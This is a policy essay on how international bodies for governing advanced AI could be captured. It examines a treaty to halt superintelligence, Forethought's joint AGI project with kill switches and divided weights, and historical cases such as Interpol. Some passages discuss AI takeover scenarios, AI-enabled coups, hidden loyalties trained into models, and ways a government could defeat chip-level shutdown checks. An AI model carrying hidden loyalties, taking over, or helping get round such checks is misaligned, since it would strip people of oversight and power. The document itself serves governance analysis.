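China is already a one-party state, and the treaty has no expiry date. If each of the two countries had a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming totalitarian, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one did so within 30 years would be about 45 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual risk, but even a small one becomes large over several decades.

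If such a government took power in one of them and started a secret project to build superintelligence, the other council member could ask for a challenge inspection, but the suspect could block it by refusing consent. It could also block any finding that it had broken the treaty. Inspectors would still be at its declared data centres, and spy satellites could look for the heat and power lines of a large hidden one. But a small site, or one inside a military base, might escape notice.

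Scher and colleagues modelled the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No state used the procedure in the Convention's first 25 years, so even this better rule guarantees little. But the proposed treaty requires consensus on a council of only two members, so each could block an inspection of itself. This would exempt the countries most capable of building superintelligence.

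A whistleblower might expose the project, and the treaty promises asylum and secrecy to anybody who reports a violation. But the technical body has to pass on everything it receives that bears on compliance. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data centre, the report might therefore go to Beijing. Anonymous channels would help, but so few people know about a secret project that the details alone could identify the source. The treaty needs an explicit exception to this requirement for whistleblowers.

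The totalitarian government could also do harm abroad. Its inspectors could refuse every medium-sized training run in countries it disliked. Taiwan would be especially exposed because, under Scher and colleagues' proposal, it would accept the rules without joining, as it does with nuclear safeguards. The Chinese government, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would then have a say over the island's most important industry.

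The totalitarian government could block the council's decisions but not direct them, like Stalin's government on the UN Security Council, so this would not quite be capture. But if the council deadlocked, the other side would have only Article XII to rely on. It would have to either bomb the hidden data centre or accept the risk, and bombing it would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

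### If the two governments worked together

The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other but protect no one else. Together, the two governments could have the director-general declare their own companies' work safe, which would let those companies train models that nobody else may train. They could cap the world's production of AI chips, keep chip-making machines away from a rising competitor and switch off chips in a country they accused of cheating. They could also amend the treaty if anyone objected.

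The other members would have no court to turn to, and the UN Security Council could not help because both governments have a veto there. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them useless. Even after leaving, it would remain a possible target under Article XII.

The two governments could do this even as rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. A shared monopoly on advanced AI might be just as attractive, but it would be unstable because each side would suspect the other of planning to keep the technology for itself.

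Other countries would still have some power outside the treaty. The Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing its chipmaking machines, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and several states have nuclear weapons. A larger council would give some of them a veto, which would make collusion harder. It would also make inspections easier to block, unless the treaty dropped the consensus rule.

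### If the director-general abused emergency powers

The director-general may immediately change the limits on training, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. MIRI has described such changes as lasting 30 days "unless the Council objects", but the treaty does not include that condition. It does give each council member a general veto over the technical body, without making clear whether the veto can end an emergency change early.

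A malicious director could suddenly lower the cluster limit or widen the research ban, putting thousands of people in breach. But the council could reverse the change within a month, and national courts would probably be slow to punish anyone under such a new rule.

Raising a limit could do permanent harm. The treaty allows "changes" to the limits, not only reductions, so a director could in theory raise both training limits far enough that a huge run needed no approval. In 30 days, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 260 times the level at which training is normally banned. The council could restore the old limit on the thirty-first day, but the model would already exist. The director would need an accomplice with a large data centre, and the inspectors there would almost certainly notice and warn their governments. Still, letting emergency changes only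 tighten the rules would easily remove the risk.

The director is otherwise the weakest of the three threats, because he or she has no army and either government could veto most of the technical body's decisions. Recalling the director also requires consensus, so one government could keep a loyal director in office until the end of the term. That would give it some control over the staff, but the director would still have to share all information with the other government.

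### Is uncontrolled development more dangerous?

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but reply that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with almost nothing to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first.

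Capture of the treaty coalition would be less severe than capture of a superintelligence. Whoever captured the coalition would control the AI industry, but other countries would keep their armies. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might be able to defeat those armies.

The probability is harder to judge, and here the reply fits badly with MIRI's other beliefs. A person can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys, and MIRI thinks one built with present methods would not. Suppose that without a treaty someone is certain to build one, and that anyone able to control it has a 20 per cent chance of setting up a lasting dictatorship. The risk of such a dictatorship is then 18 per cent if developers have a 90 per cent chance of controlling the superintelligence, but only 2 per cent if they have a 10 per cent chance, because in most other cases the AI itself takes over. A pessimist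 about control therefore has an excellent reason to want the treaty, but that reason is to prevent extinction rather than tyranny. The reply should do more to persuade people who think developers probably can control a superintelligence.

The treaty would also postpone the danger without removing it. Scher and colleagues imagine that the halt might end once the world can build superintelligence safely, perhaps through an internationally monitored project. The council would decide when that was possible. If one of its members had become totalitarian by then, the world might end up controlled by a dictator instead of a few company executives.

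The treaty would also do little about the AI that governments already have. It restricts training, so governments could keep using existing models to watch their citizens. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models then were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if more capable models appeared before the treaty, inspectors would have to monitor what people do with AI as well as how companies train it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might need more surveillance than the one they drafted.

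Their comparison is also too narrow, because it considers only this treaty and no treaty. A third option is a similar treaty with a neutral court, inspections that neither side can block and amendments that need wider consent. The United States and China might refuse to sign it, and Scher and colleagues evidently wrote their version with that in mind. But the risk of having no treaty does not justify weaknesses that better drafting could remove.

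### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and domestic tracking of chips, then moving to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and finally to limits that both countries have tested.

The United States and China have taken one small step of this kind. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The talks would be called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents the countries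 would report or what information they would share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. Agents built with OpenAI's models had recently done something similar to the AI platform Hugging Face. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents.

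The American government does not want to go much further. After the summit, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A few days earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). The United States also planned to press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

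At home, the United States has relied on promises. On 29 September, Trump and six American technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Many other governments want international rules. The Irish Times reports that more than 20 leaders backed a call by Norway and Finland for compulsory independent tests of new models. The leaders also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and help verify them. China did not sign the call, but its UN ambassador supported a global framework based on consensus. Much of this support comes from a wish to prevent a few companies or a couple of great powers from controlling AI. Governments with this concern would have good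 reason to reject a council consisting of the United States and China.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). The September agreement does not let either country inspect the other's data centres, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that it might already be close to the most the two countries can manage.

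## A proposed international project to build advanced AI

Another way to keep superintelligence out of one ruler's hands is for several countries to build it together. On 26 January 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published two linked notes on this idea. One argues that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) might end up governing the world, and the other proposes a design for an international project with that danger in mind. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, including the best experts, which is a higher bar than many people set.

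### From an AI project to a world government

The argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins with whom an AGI obeys. Its developers have to write down the goals and rules it should follow, and the project's board would normally make the final decision on them. If the developers can make the AGI follow those rules reliably, the board controls it and every later system it helps build.

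The AGI might then take over the research that improves AI, so each generation speeds up the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If it were large enough, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else still had much weaker AI. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Nobody could force the project to give power back, though it could choose to, perhaps by publishing the model.

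This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Developers must be able to control the AI. Progress must be too fast for other countries to respond in time, and it must continue long enough to produce an overwhelming lead. It must also happen mostly inside the project, without relying on suppliers who could halt it. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one, but it gives no probability that all these assumptions hold together. It also describes a less dramatic outcome in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up and existing governments cope.

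The least certain step is from better software to control of other countries. AI can do research at the speed of computers, but building drones takes factories, metal and electricity. Disarming Russia or China without bloodshed would mean disabling almost every missile submarine and launcher at once, and either country might attack the project's data centres if it saw this coming. A superintelligence might find a way around these obstacles. It might not need to, because a project with far more wealth and better weapons than anyone else could dominate most countries while a few nuclear powers held out.

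In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about such a project since first drafting the plan, partly because an intelligence explosion driven by software alone now seems more likely to be modest. A modest explosion would also weaken the argument about world government.

### A coup without soldiers

Dictators have always depended on people who could refuse to help them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit. If machines can fight, police the streets, read intercepted messages and run ministries, a ruler would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials.

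Advanced AI could help someone seize power in several ways. A head of government could commission AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and the model might pass it on to the successors it helps design. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. An elected president would have an advantage in each case, because he already commands an army and could present each step as a matter of national security.

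Developers could train an AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But that depends on who writes its instructions and who is allowed to check them, and governments tend to keep military projects secret. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

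AI could also help a dictatorship with the succession problem Bryan Caplan described. A police force of machines might keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders regardless of what his heirs believed.

### Intelsat as a model

Forethought bases its project on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member had votes in proportion to its use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes. If members had not agreed after 60 days, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together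 held exactly that share, so the European members could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

The first agreements were temporary. When permanent ones replaced them in 1973, the members capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to take over management from the American company that had run the system.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have essential roles in the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might then agree to join. China, Taiwan and any other country could buy a stake later.

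The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would aim for a lead long enough that the developers could stop for months at dangerous moments. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project without its permission. This limit is a thousand times the level at which MIRI's proposed halt would ban training.

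Countries that accept the limit without joining would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. That penalty might be tolerable today, but if AI did most of the world's work, it would amount to a general embargo. This would be far harsher than the tariff of a few per cent in William Nordhaus's climate club. Whoever controlled the project would also control this penalty.

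Forethought thinks the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips by joining the project. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if the United States went ahead alone. Forethought admits that such threats are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power.

### Who would win the votes?

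The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would hold 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be allocated according to equity, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would win all of them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty counts these among the major decisions:

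- choosing the company that develops the AGI
- setting limits on the rules the AGI follows
- deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone with enough chips needs to run it)
- refusing a new member, or deciding whether a country is in good standing
- enforcing or amending the treaty.

The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48 per cent of the vote. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. All nine founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds required, so they could pass one without outside votes. If one founder with an average stake dropped out, the others would have about 65 per cent and would need votes from outside.

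These figures change if some shares carry no votes. Suppose companies bought the entire 23 per cent, and the project calculated each country's vote as a share of the 77 per cent that countries held. The United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. This rescaling is an assumption, because the proposal does not specify how to treat non-voting shares. If the project instead required two-thirds of all equity, each share a company bought would work like a vote against every major decision.

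The proposal is also unclear on whether countries in good standing would vote with their 10 per cent or only collect profits. The table shows the rescaled results for both cases.

| Whose shares carry votes | Points that count | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with the 23 per cent sold to countries | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
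| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States reaches two-thirds alone whenever 78 or fewer points count. If countries in good standing can vote, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points for this to happen, which seems unlikely. If those countries can't vote, 12 points would be enough. The United States could also reach two-thirds without any company buying shares, because the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages and unsold shares presumably don't vote either. If so, it would have two-thirds on the first day and lose it only as other countries bought in.

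The only remaining check would then be the rule that six founders must agree. The rule is useful because the United States and its four intelligence allies would still need the consent of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. But it appears only in Forethought's summary of the plan. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the vote share and does not mention the founders. Under that text, an American government with 67.5 per cent could amend the treaty by itself and remove any other protection in it. The omission may be an oversight, and it is easy to correct.

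A harder problem is that some dangerous decisions may count as ordinary. The draft lets the organisation change the 10^27 limit on outside training but does not list this as a major decision, so the United States could apparently tighten the limit for everyone else. The list includes deploying a model, but it is unclear whether this covers use inside the project, where a small group could exploit a powerful model that the public never sees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a purely American project in which internal use would need approval from more than a simple majority of a board of technical experts. The report excludes the wider risk of concentrated power from its scope, but the international treaty could borrow this rule.

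### Could the other founders stop a seizure?

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. An American president trying to seize them might begin with legal powers instead of troops. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence, though people dispute whether the president could use it to take over AI development. Forethought proposes two physical safeguards against an American seizure.

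The first is a set of kill switches in the data centres, accessible to the leaders of all the founders. It is unclear whether one leader could use them alone. Bostrom describes a more careful version, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the data centre a signed message. The computers run only as long as enough messages arrive. If the eight foreign founders held keys and the computers needed three messages, the computers would stop if six or more of those founders withheld theirs. This design is better than a switch that needs a signal to stop the machines, which a government could defeat by cutting a cable.

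Remote switches also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the training data centres cut off from outside networks, and points out that this rules out a remote shutdown device. Officials could carry the signed messages in by hand, and the machines would stop if guards turned the officials away. But the government controlling the building would also have the chips, and its engineers could try to remove the part that checks the messages. Many of the people who know those chips best work for Nvidia, an American company. A government planning a seizure could prepare a way around this check months in advance.

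The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six must agree to unlock them. Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. To require six people, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders who pooled their points would still learn nothing about the secret.

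This would protect a copy in storage very well. But the weights have to be unlocked for the model to run, so any American data centre running it would hold a usable copy. Some chips keep data encrypted even while they process it, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several protections of this kind. The contractor would probably also be an American company. Even if the weights were lost, its staff would know how to train another model, and half the computers would still be in the United States.

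The safeguards would therefore probably delay a seizure rather than prevent it. How useful the delay is depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves over years, a few months would give the other founders time to stop supplying chipmaking equipment and continue the work on their own half of the computers. If it improves as fast as assumed in the argument about world government, a few weeks might be decisive, and the government that seized the AGI might use it to break the remaining locks. The safeguards are therefore weakest when progress is fast, which is the scenario that makes them necessary. They might still deter a president who could not be sure that the seized machines would run.

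Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches. It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Most of the chips in the American half would then keep working, unless foreign founders owned many of them.

The kind of defection Forethought fears has a precedent. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to share atomic technology, and to continue after the war unless both countries decided otherwise. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. Intelsat is a more encouraging example, since the United States gave up its majority as expected. But the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, so it had a continuing reason to satisfy them. Forethought's treaty would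 also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might no longer need anything from its partners.

### One Western project or several?

An earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concluded with great uncertainty that putting all Western work on AGI into one project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

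The best reason for a single project is that, without Western rivals to race, it could take more time over safety. It could also be better protected against spies. Forethought, however, doubts that these benefits are as large as they look. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, since companies publish safety research to look responsible and look for faults in each other's products. China might respond to a merger by combining its own companies and trying harder to steal the model. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings for spies to target.

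An advantage of having several projects is that each can watch the others. Their engineers have the skill and the motive to expose a competitor's hidden loyalties. The projects also have to sell good AI to the public to stay in business, so no small group can easily keep the best systems to itself. A single project could promise to sell access and submit to outside checks, as competing projects must do to survive, but Forethought points out that a powerful project could reverse these policies.

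One of the companies might still pull far ahead. To prevent this, the 2024 paper suggests that governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. These measures are sensible against an ambitious company but would do much less against an ambitious president, because nearly all the leading Western companies are American, and the government enforcing the rules could order all of them to cooperate with it.

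Forethought's 2026 plan is more favourable to centralisation, tentatively calling an international project the most desirable feasible option. The main difference is that foreign governments would share control. The 2024 paper asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful. To prevent this, the 2026 plan proposes supermajorities, kill switches and divided weights. But supermajorities work only if the strongest member obeys the treaty, and kill switches and divided weights would probably only slow that member down, so the 2024 objection still largely applies.

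### A company that anyone can invest in

Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, is closer to how companies already develop AI. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom is not strongly convinced of the idea, but he thinks it is more likely than a new international body to be ready in time.

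Wide ownership is meant to protect the companies from seizure. Politicians and rich people in many countries, including the United States, would lose money if a government seized the companies, so they would have a personal reason to resist. Foreign rivals could buy into the leading project instead of sabotaging it. Power would also be divided between the company and the government, since each could refuse to cooperate with the other.

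Bostrom also thinks property law is a firmer basis than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

But compensation is a poor remedy for losing control of an AGI. The Constitution lets the government take property for public use as long as it pays, so shareholders who won in court would get money and the government would keep the technology. Courts are also slow. Bostrom notes that the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and that the Supreme Court ordered compensation in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

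Owning a share might not bring much influence either. One version of Bostrom's proposal has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that the most powerful class might go to founders and other key parties. A million of those shares would carry as many votes as a billion one-vote shares. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But the companies' present owners would have to agree to that, and several have worked hard to keep control.

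Several companies with foreign shareholders would probably be a better defence against a would-be dictator in Washington than one national project, because he would have to take over more organisations and anger more powerful people. These companies have fewer advantages over Forethought's coalition, where foreign governments would have formal votes and half of the computers. The coalition's weakness is that it would concentrate Western AI development in one project, leaving no other if it failed to restrain the United States.

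### Harder to seize, harder to check

Even a coalition that restrained its own members would be hard for other countries to restrain. Forethought observes that a private company is the least likely builder to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and step in. No domestic authority can do that to a government's project, but other countries could threaten war or cut off its chips. A coalition would have more military power than any one member and might include the whole chip industry, so outsiders would have little to threaten it with. Countries that joined would make it harder for one member to seize the project, but they could no longer oppose it from outside if the project itself became oppressive.

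The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought regrets this but does not think it would do much harm in the long run. It argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This is an odd way to measure representation, because it would put an oligarchy of 10,000 people halfway between a dictatorship and a democracy of 100 million.

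Forethought also argues that democracies are safer partners. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought adds that the typical leader of a democracy is less likely to want to be a dictator than one picked at random. This is a good argument for requiring the founders' consent to major decisions, but it does not help with ordinary decisions, which the American president's representative would make alone.

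Under the plan, the project would reassure outsiders by offering them profits and promising to respect their sovereignty. The money would give them a reason not to attack or steal the model, but they would have no way to enforce the promise against a project with superintelligence. Taiwan might keep some influence as an outsider, because the project would need its chip factories. But it also depends on American help to deter a Chinese invasion, and it would risk losing that help if it used its influence against the United States.

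## How the cases compare

The German takeover of the international police commission in 1938 is the only full capture among the eight cases. The Baruch Plan, the treaty to halt superintelligence and the joint AGI project are untested proposals, so the table lists their weak points instead of events.

| Case | Strongest power held or proposed | Route to capture | Who could resist | Was the damage reversed? | Cost of weak enforcement |
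|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police commission, 1938–45 | Shared files and wanted notices | Seizure, through its Vienna office | Police outside German control; the Allied armies | Partly: members rebuilt it in 1946 | It had no money or staff of its own with which to resist its host |
| Interpol today | Red notices and databases | Misuse of shared tools | Its review commission; courts in the arresting country | Partly, and often only after an arrest | Nobody at the centre can free a person held by mistake |
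| Baruch Plan (untested) | Ownership of dangerous atomic plants; punishment without a veto | Control of staff and votes | The great powers, with their own armies | Untested | No authority, and a nuclear arms race |
| UN Security Council and inspectorates | Binding sanctions; authority for war | Aid or threats for votes; control of staff and money | Other permanent members; national and European courts | Partly: Kadi left the blacklist, but Bustani did not return to his post | Permanent members and their allies go unpunished |
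| World Health Organization | A duty to report outbreaks; non-binding advice | No capture shown; it depends on governments for information | Every government, by ignoring the advice | Partly: it later criticised China | Poor information in the first weeks of COVID-19 |
| Trade penalties | Import bans, tariffs and charges | Threats before a vote, in the shipping case | Other large markets | Not yet, for shipping | A later and weaker rule on ships' emissions |
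| Treaty to halt superintelligence (untested) | Control of chips; strikes on data centres | Political change in the United States or China | The other council member; states with chip industries or nuclear weapons | Untested | Possibly a superintelligence built in secret |
| Joint AGI project (untested) | The most advanced AI; a trade embargo | Seizure by the American government, or political change within it | The other founders, if AI improves slowly enough | Untested | Possibly a race that nobody can slow down |

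Germany captured one of the weakest bodies, which shows that a body can be worth capturing even when it cannot compel anyone. This does not prove that weakness invites capture, because there is no strong global body to compare it with.

In other cases, governments found easier methods than capture. China could have an exile arrested in Morocco through Interpol, and the United States could delay the shipping charge at the IMO, without controlling either body. A government has little reason to seek lasting control if it can get what it wants from one notice or one vote.

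Most of the effective resistance came from outside the bodies themselves. Allied armies ended German control of the police commission, and European judges pressured the Security Council to reform its blacklist. The main exception is Interpol's review commission, which usually acts only after someone complains.

The harm done by weak enforcement is the least certain part of the comparison, because better information from Wuhan might not have changed what other governments did, and Stalin would probably have built a bomb anyway.

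### Are these cases typical?

A handful of well-known cases cannot show how often capture happens, because bodies where something went wrong attract the most attention. Political scientists have studied much larger samples, measuring the rules organisations adopt and how governments behave inside them, though they did not count captures.

Dictatorships might weaken the organisations they belong to, since other members could use majority votes or independent staff against them. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) tested this on 40 organisations between 1950 and 2019. The study scored how much authority each organisation gave to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts, how far it decided by majority, and how much access it gave to outsiders such as campaign groups. It then compared each organisation's scores over time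 as its members became more or less democratic, measured on a 0 to 1 index of electoral democracy.

Across all 40 organisations, the members' average level of democracy made no detectable difference to the rules. It did matter in general-purpose organisations, such as the European Union, which can take up almost any subject. There, a rise of 0.1 in the democracy index went with a rise of 0.05 in the score for majority voting, which also runs from 0 to 1. An organisation's score would rise by about that much if it moved from unanimity to a supermajority in both drafting and approving the budget. Tallberg and Vikberg found no clear relationship in the 23 organisations with one fixed task. They argue this is because a dictator has less to fear from a body that cannot extend its work into elections or human rights.

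The WHO is one of the paper's examples of a body with a fixed task, and Interpol and the IMO also fit that description. If the result applies to them, such bodies will tend to keep their formal powers even as their members become less democratic. That would help enforcement, but anyone who later captured one of these bodies would inherit its powers intact.

The difference between the two kinds of organisation remained in 58 of 62 alternative calculations. But the study shows only a correlation, and something else may have changed both the members and the rules. It also measures written rules, which can stay the same while the people applying them change, so the police commission might have scored about the same in 1939 as in 1937.

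Other evidence suggests that written rules are a poor guide to a body's character. Tallberg and Vikberg cite a comparison of about 400 founding treaties, which found that organisations run by dictatorships protect their staff's independence on paper much as others do. Emmons, in *International Organizations* (2020), looked at bodies founded since the Cold War. Human rights appear in the founding treaties of 14 of the 15 whose members were, on average, only partly democratic, but in just 10 of the 21 whose members were mostly democratic.

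Votes are better evidence of what governments do. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2022), in *The Authoritarian Trojan Horse Threatening Liberal International Organizations*, examined 13,749 votes on resolutions about particular countries between 2006 and 2021 in the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states. They counted a state as backsliding if its score on the same democracy index had fallen by at least 0.1 since 2006.

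The odds of voting no instead of yes were about twice as high for backsliding states as for other states. For example, if other states cast one no for every nine yeses, backsliding states would cast two, and noes would make up about 18 per cent of their yes-or-no votes, compared with 10 per cent for other states. When Meyerrose and Nooruddin left out closed autocracies, which hold no real multi-party elections, the odds were 9.6 times as high. Because the estimate changes this much with the sample, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

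Meyerrose and Nooruddin changed the definition of backsliding for the published article, *Trojan horses in liberal international organizations?* (2023). The new definition covers only states that started as democracies and measures their decline from 1995. *Trojan horses* still finds that backsliding states are more likely to vote no, but only 14 members of the Council met the new definition, so a few countries could account for much of the result.

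These votes are evidence of obstruction but fall well short of capture. The Council adopted all 189 resolutions in the sample, so the backsliding states lost every time. The sample leaves out resolutions that failed and those that supporters never proposed because they expected to lose, so it probably understates what obstruction achieves.

Meyerrose and Nooruddin also studied 32,598 recommendations from the regular reviews in which governments comment on each other's human rights. When reviewing 19 long-established democracies, backsliding states raised more issues than other states did and asked for more demanding action. In their recommendations to all countries, they put more emphasis on economic development and less on free expression. This looks like an attempt to embarrass critics and change the subject, although some of the criticism may have been deserved.

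*Undermining Liberal International Organizations from Within*, by Lipps and Jacob, covers about 400,000 votes in the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Illiberal parties dissented considerably more often than liberal ones, but less so when they governed at home. Perhaps a party in power has more to lose from open conflict and can get more through quiet bargaining.

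Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations*, review this field without adding their own dataset. They argue that an illiberal government's influence depends on its wealth, its ability to form voting blocs, whether the rules let one state block a decision, and whether it can win important posts. In 2021, for instance, Interpol's members elected a general from the United Arab Emirates as president, although his country was one of the main countries accused of abusing red notices. In 2023 Hungary threatened to veto the EU's support for Ukrainian membership and got the EU to release much of the money it had been withholding from Hungary.

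Cottiero and colleagues warn against overstating the challenge, because some illiberal coalitions achieve far more than others. They also call for much more research on whether votes and posts change what organisations do. On present evidence, Russia's veto of the North Korea panel is fairly typical of how such governments behave, while Germany's takeover of the police commission is exceptional. None of these studies estimates the probability of capture.

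### What each safeguard blocks and what it costs

Every common safeguard makes at least one route to capture harder, but each also has a cost and may make another route easier.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost | What it can make easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Winning votes by aid or threats | Blocks justified decisions too | A new dictatorship inherits the veto and can prevent any correction |
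| Weighted votes | Buying the votes of many small states | Small states have little say | Political change in the largest member matters more |
| Independent court | Dismissing officials or punishing people on a pretext | Slow decisions; trouble with secret evidence | Governments may try to control the choice of judges |
| Fixed budget | Steering the work through donations | Members lose a way to punish waste | A captor keeps the income |
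| Narrow mandate | Using the body for unrelated aims | New dangers may fall outside it | Governments disguise political aims as permitted ones |
| Expiry date | Keeping a captured power in force | Useful powers lapse too | Each renewal is another chance to buy or threaten votes |
| Right of exit | Locking members into a captured body | Rule-breakers can leave as well | The captor's share of the votes grows when opponents go |
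| Enforcement left to members | Seizing the means of enforcement | Uneven and slow action | Members with large markets can punish whom they like |

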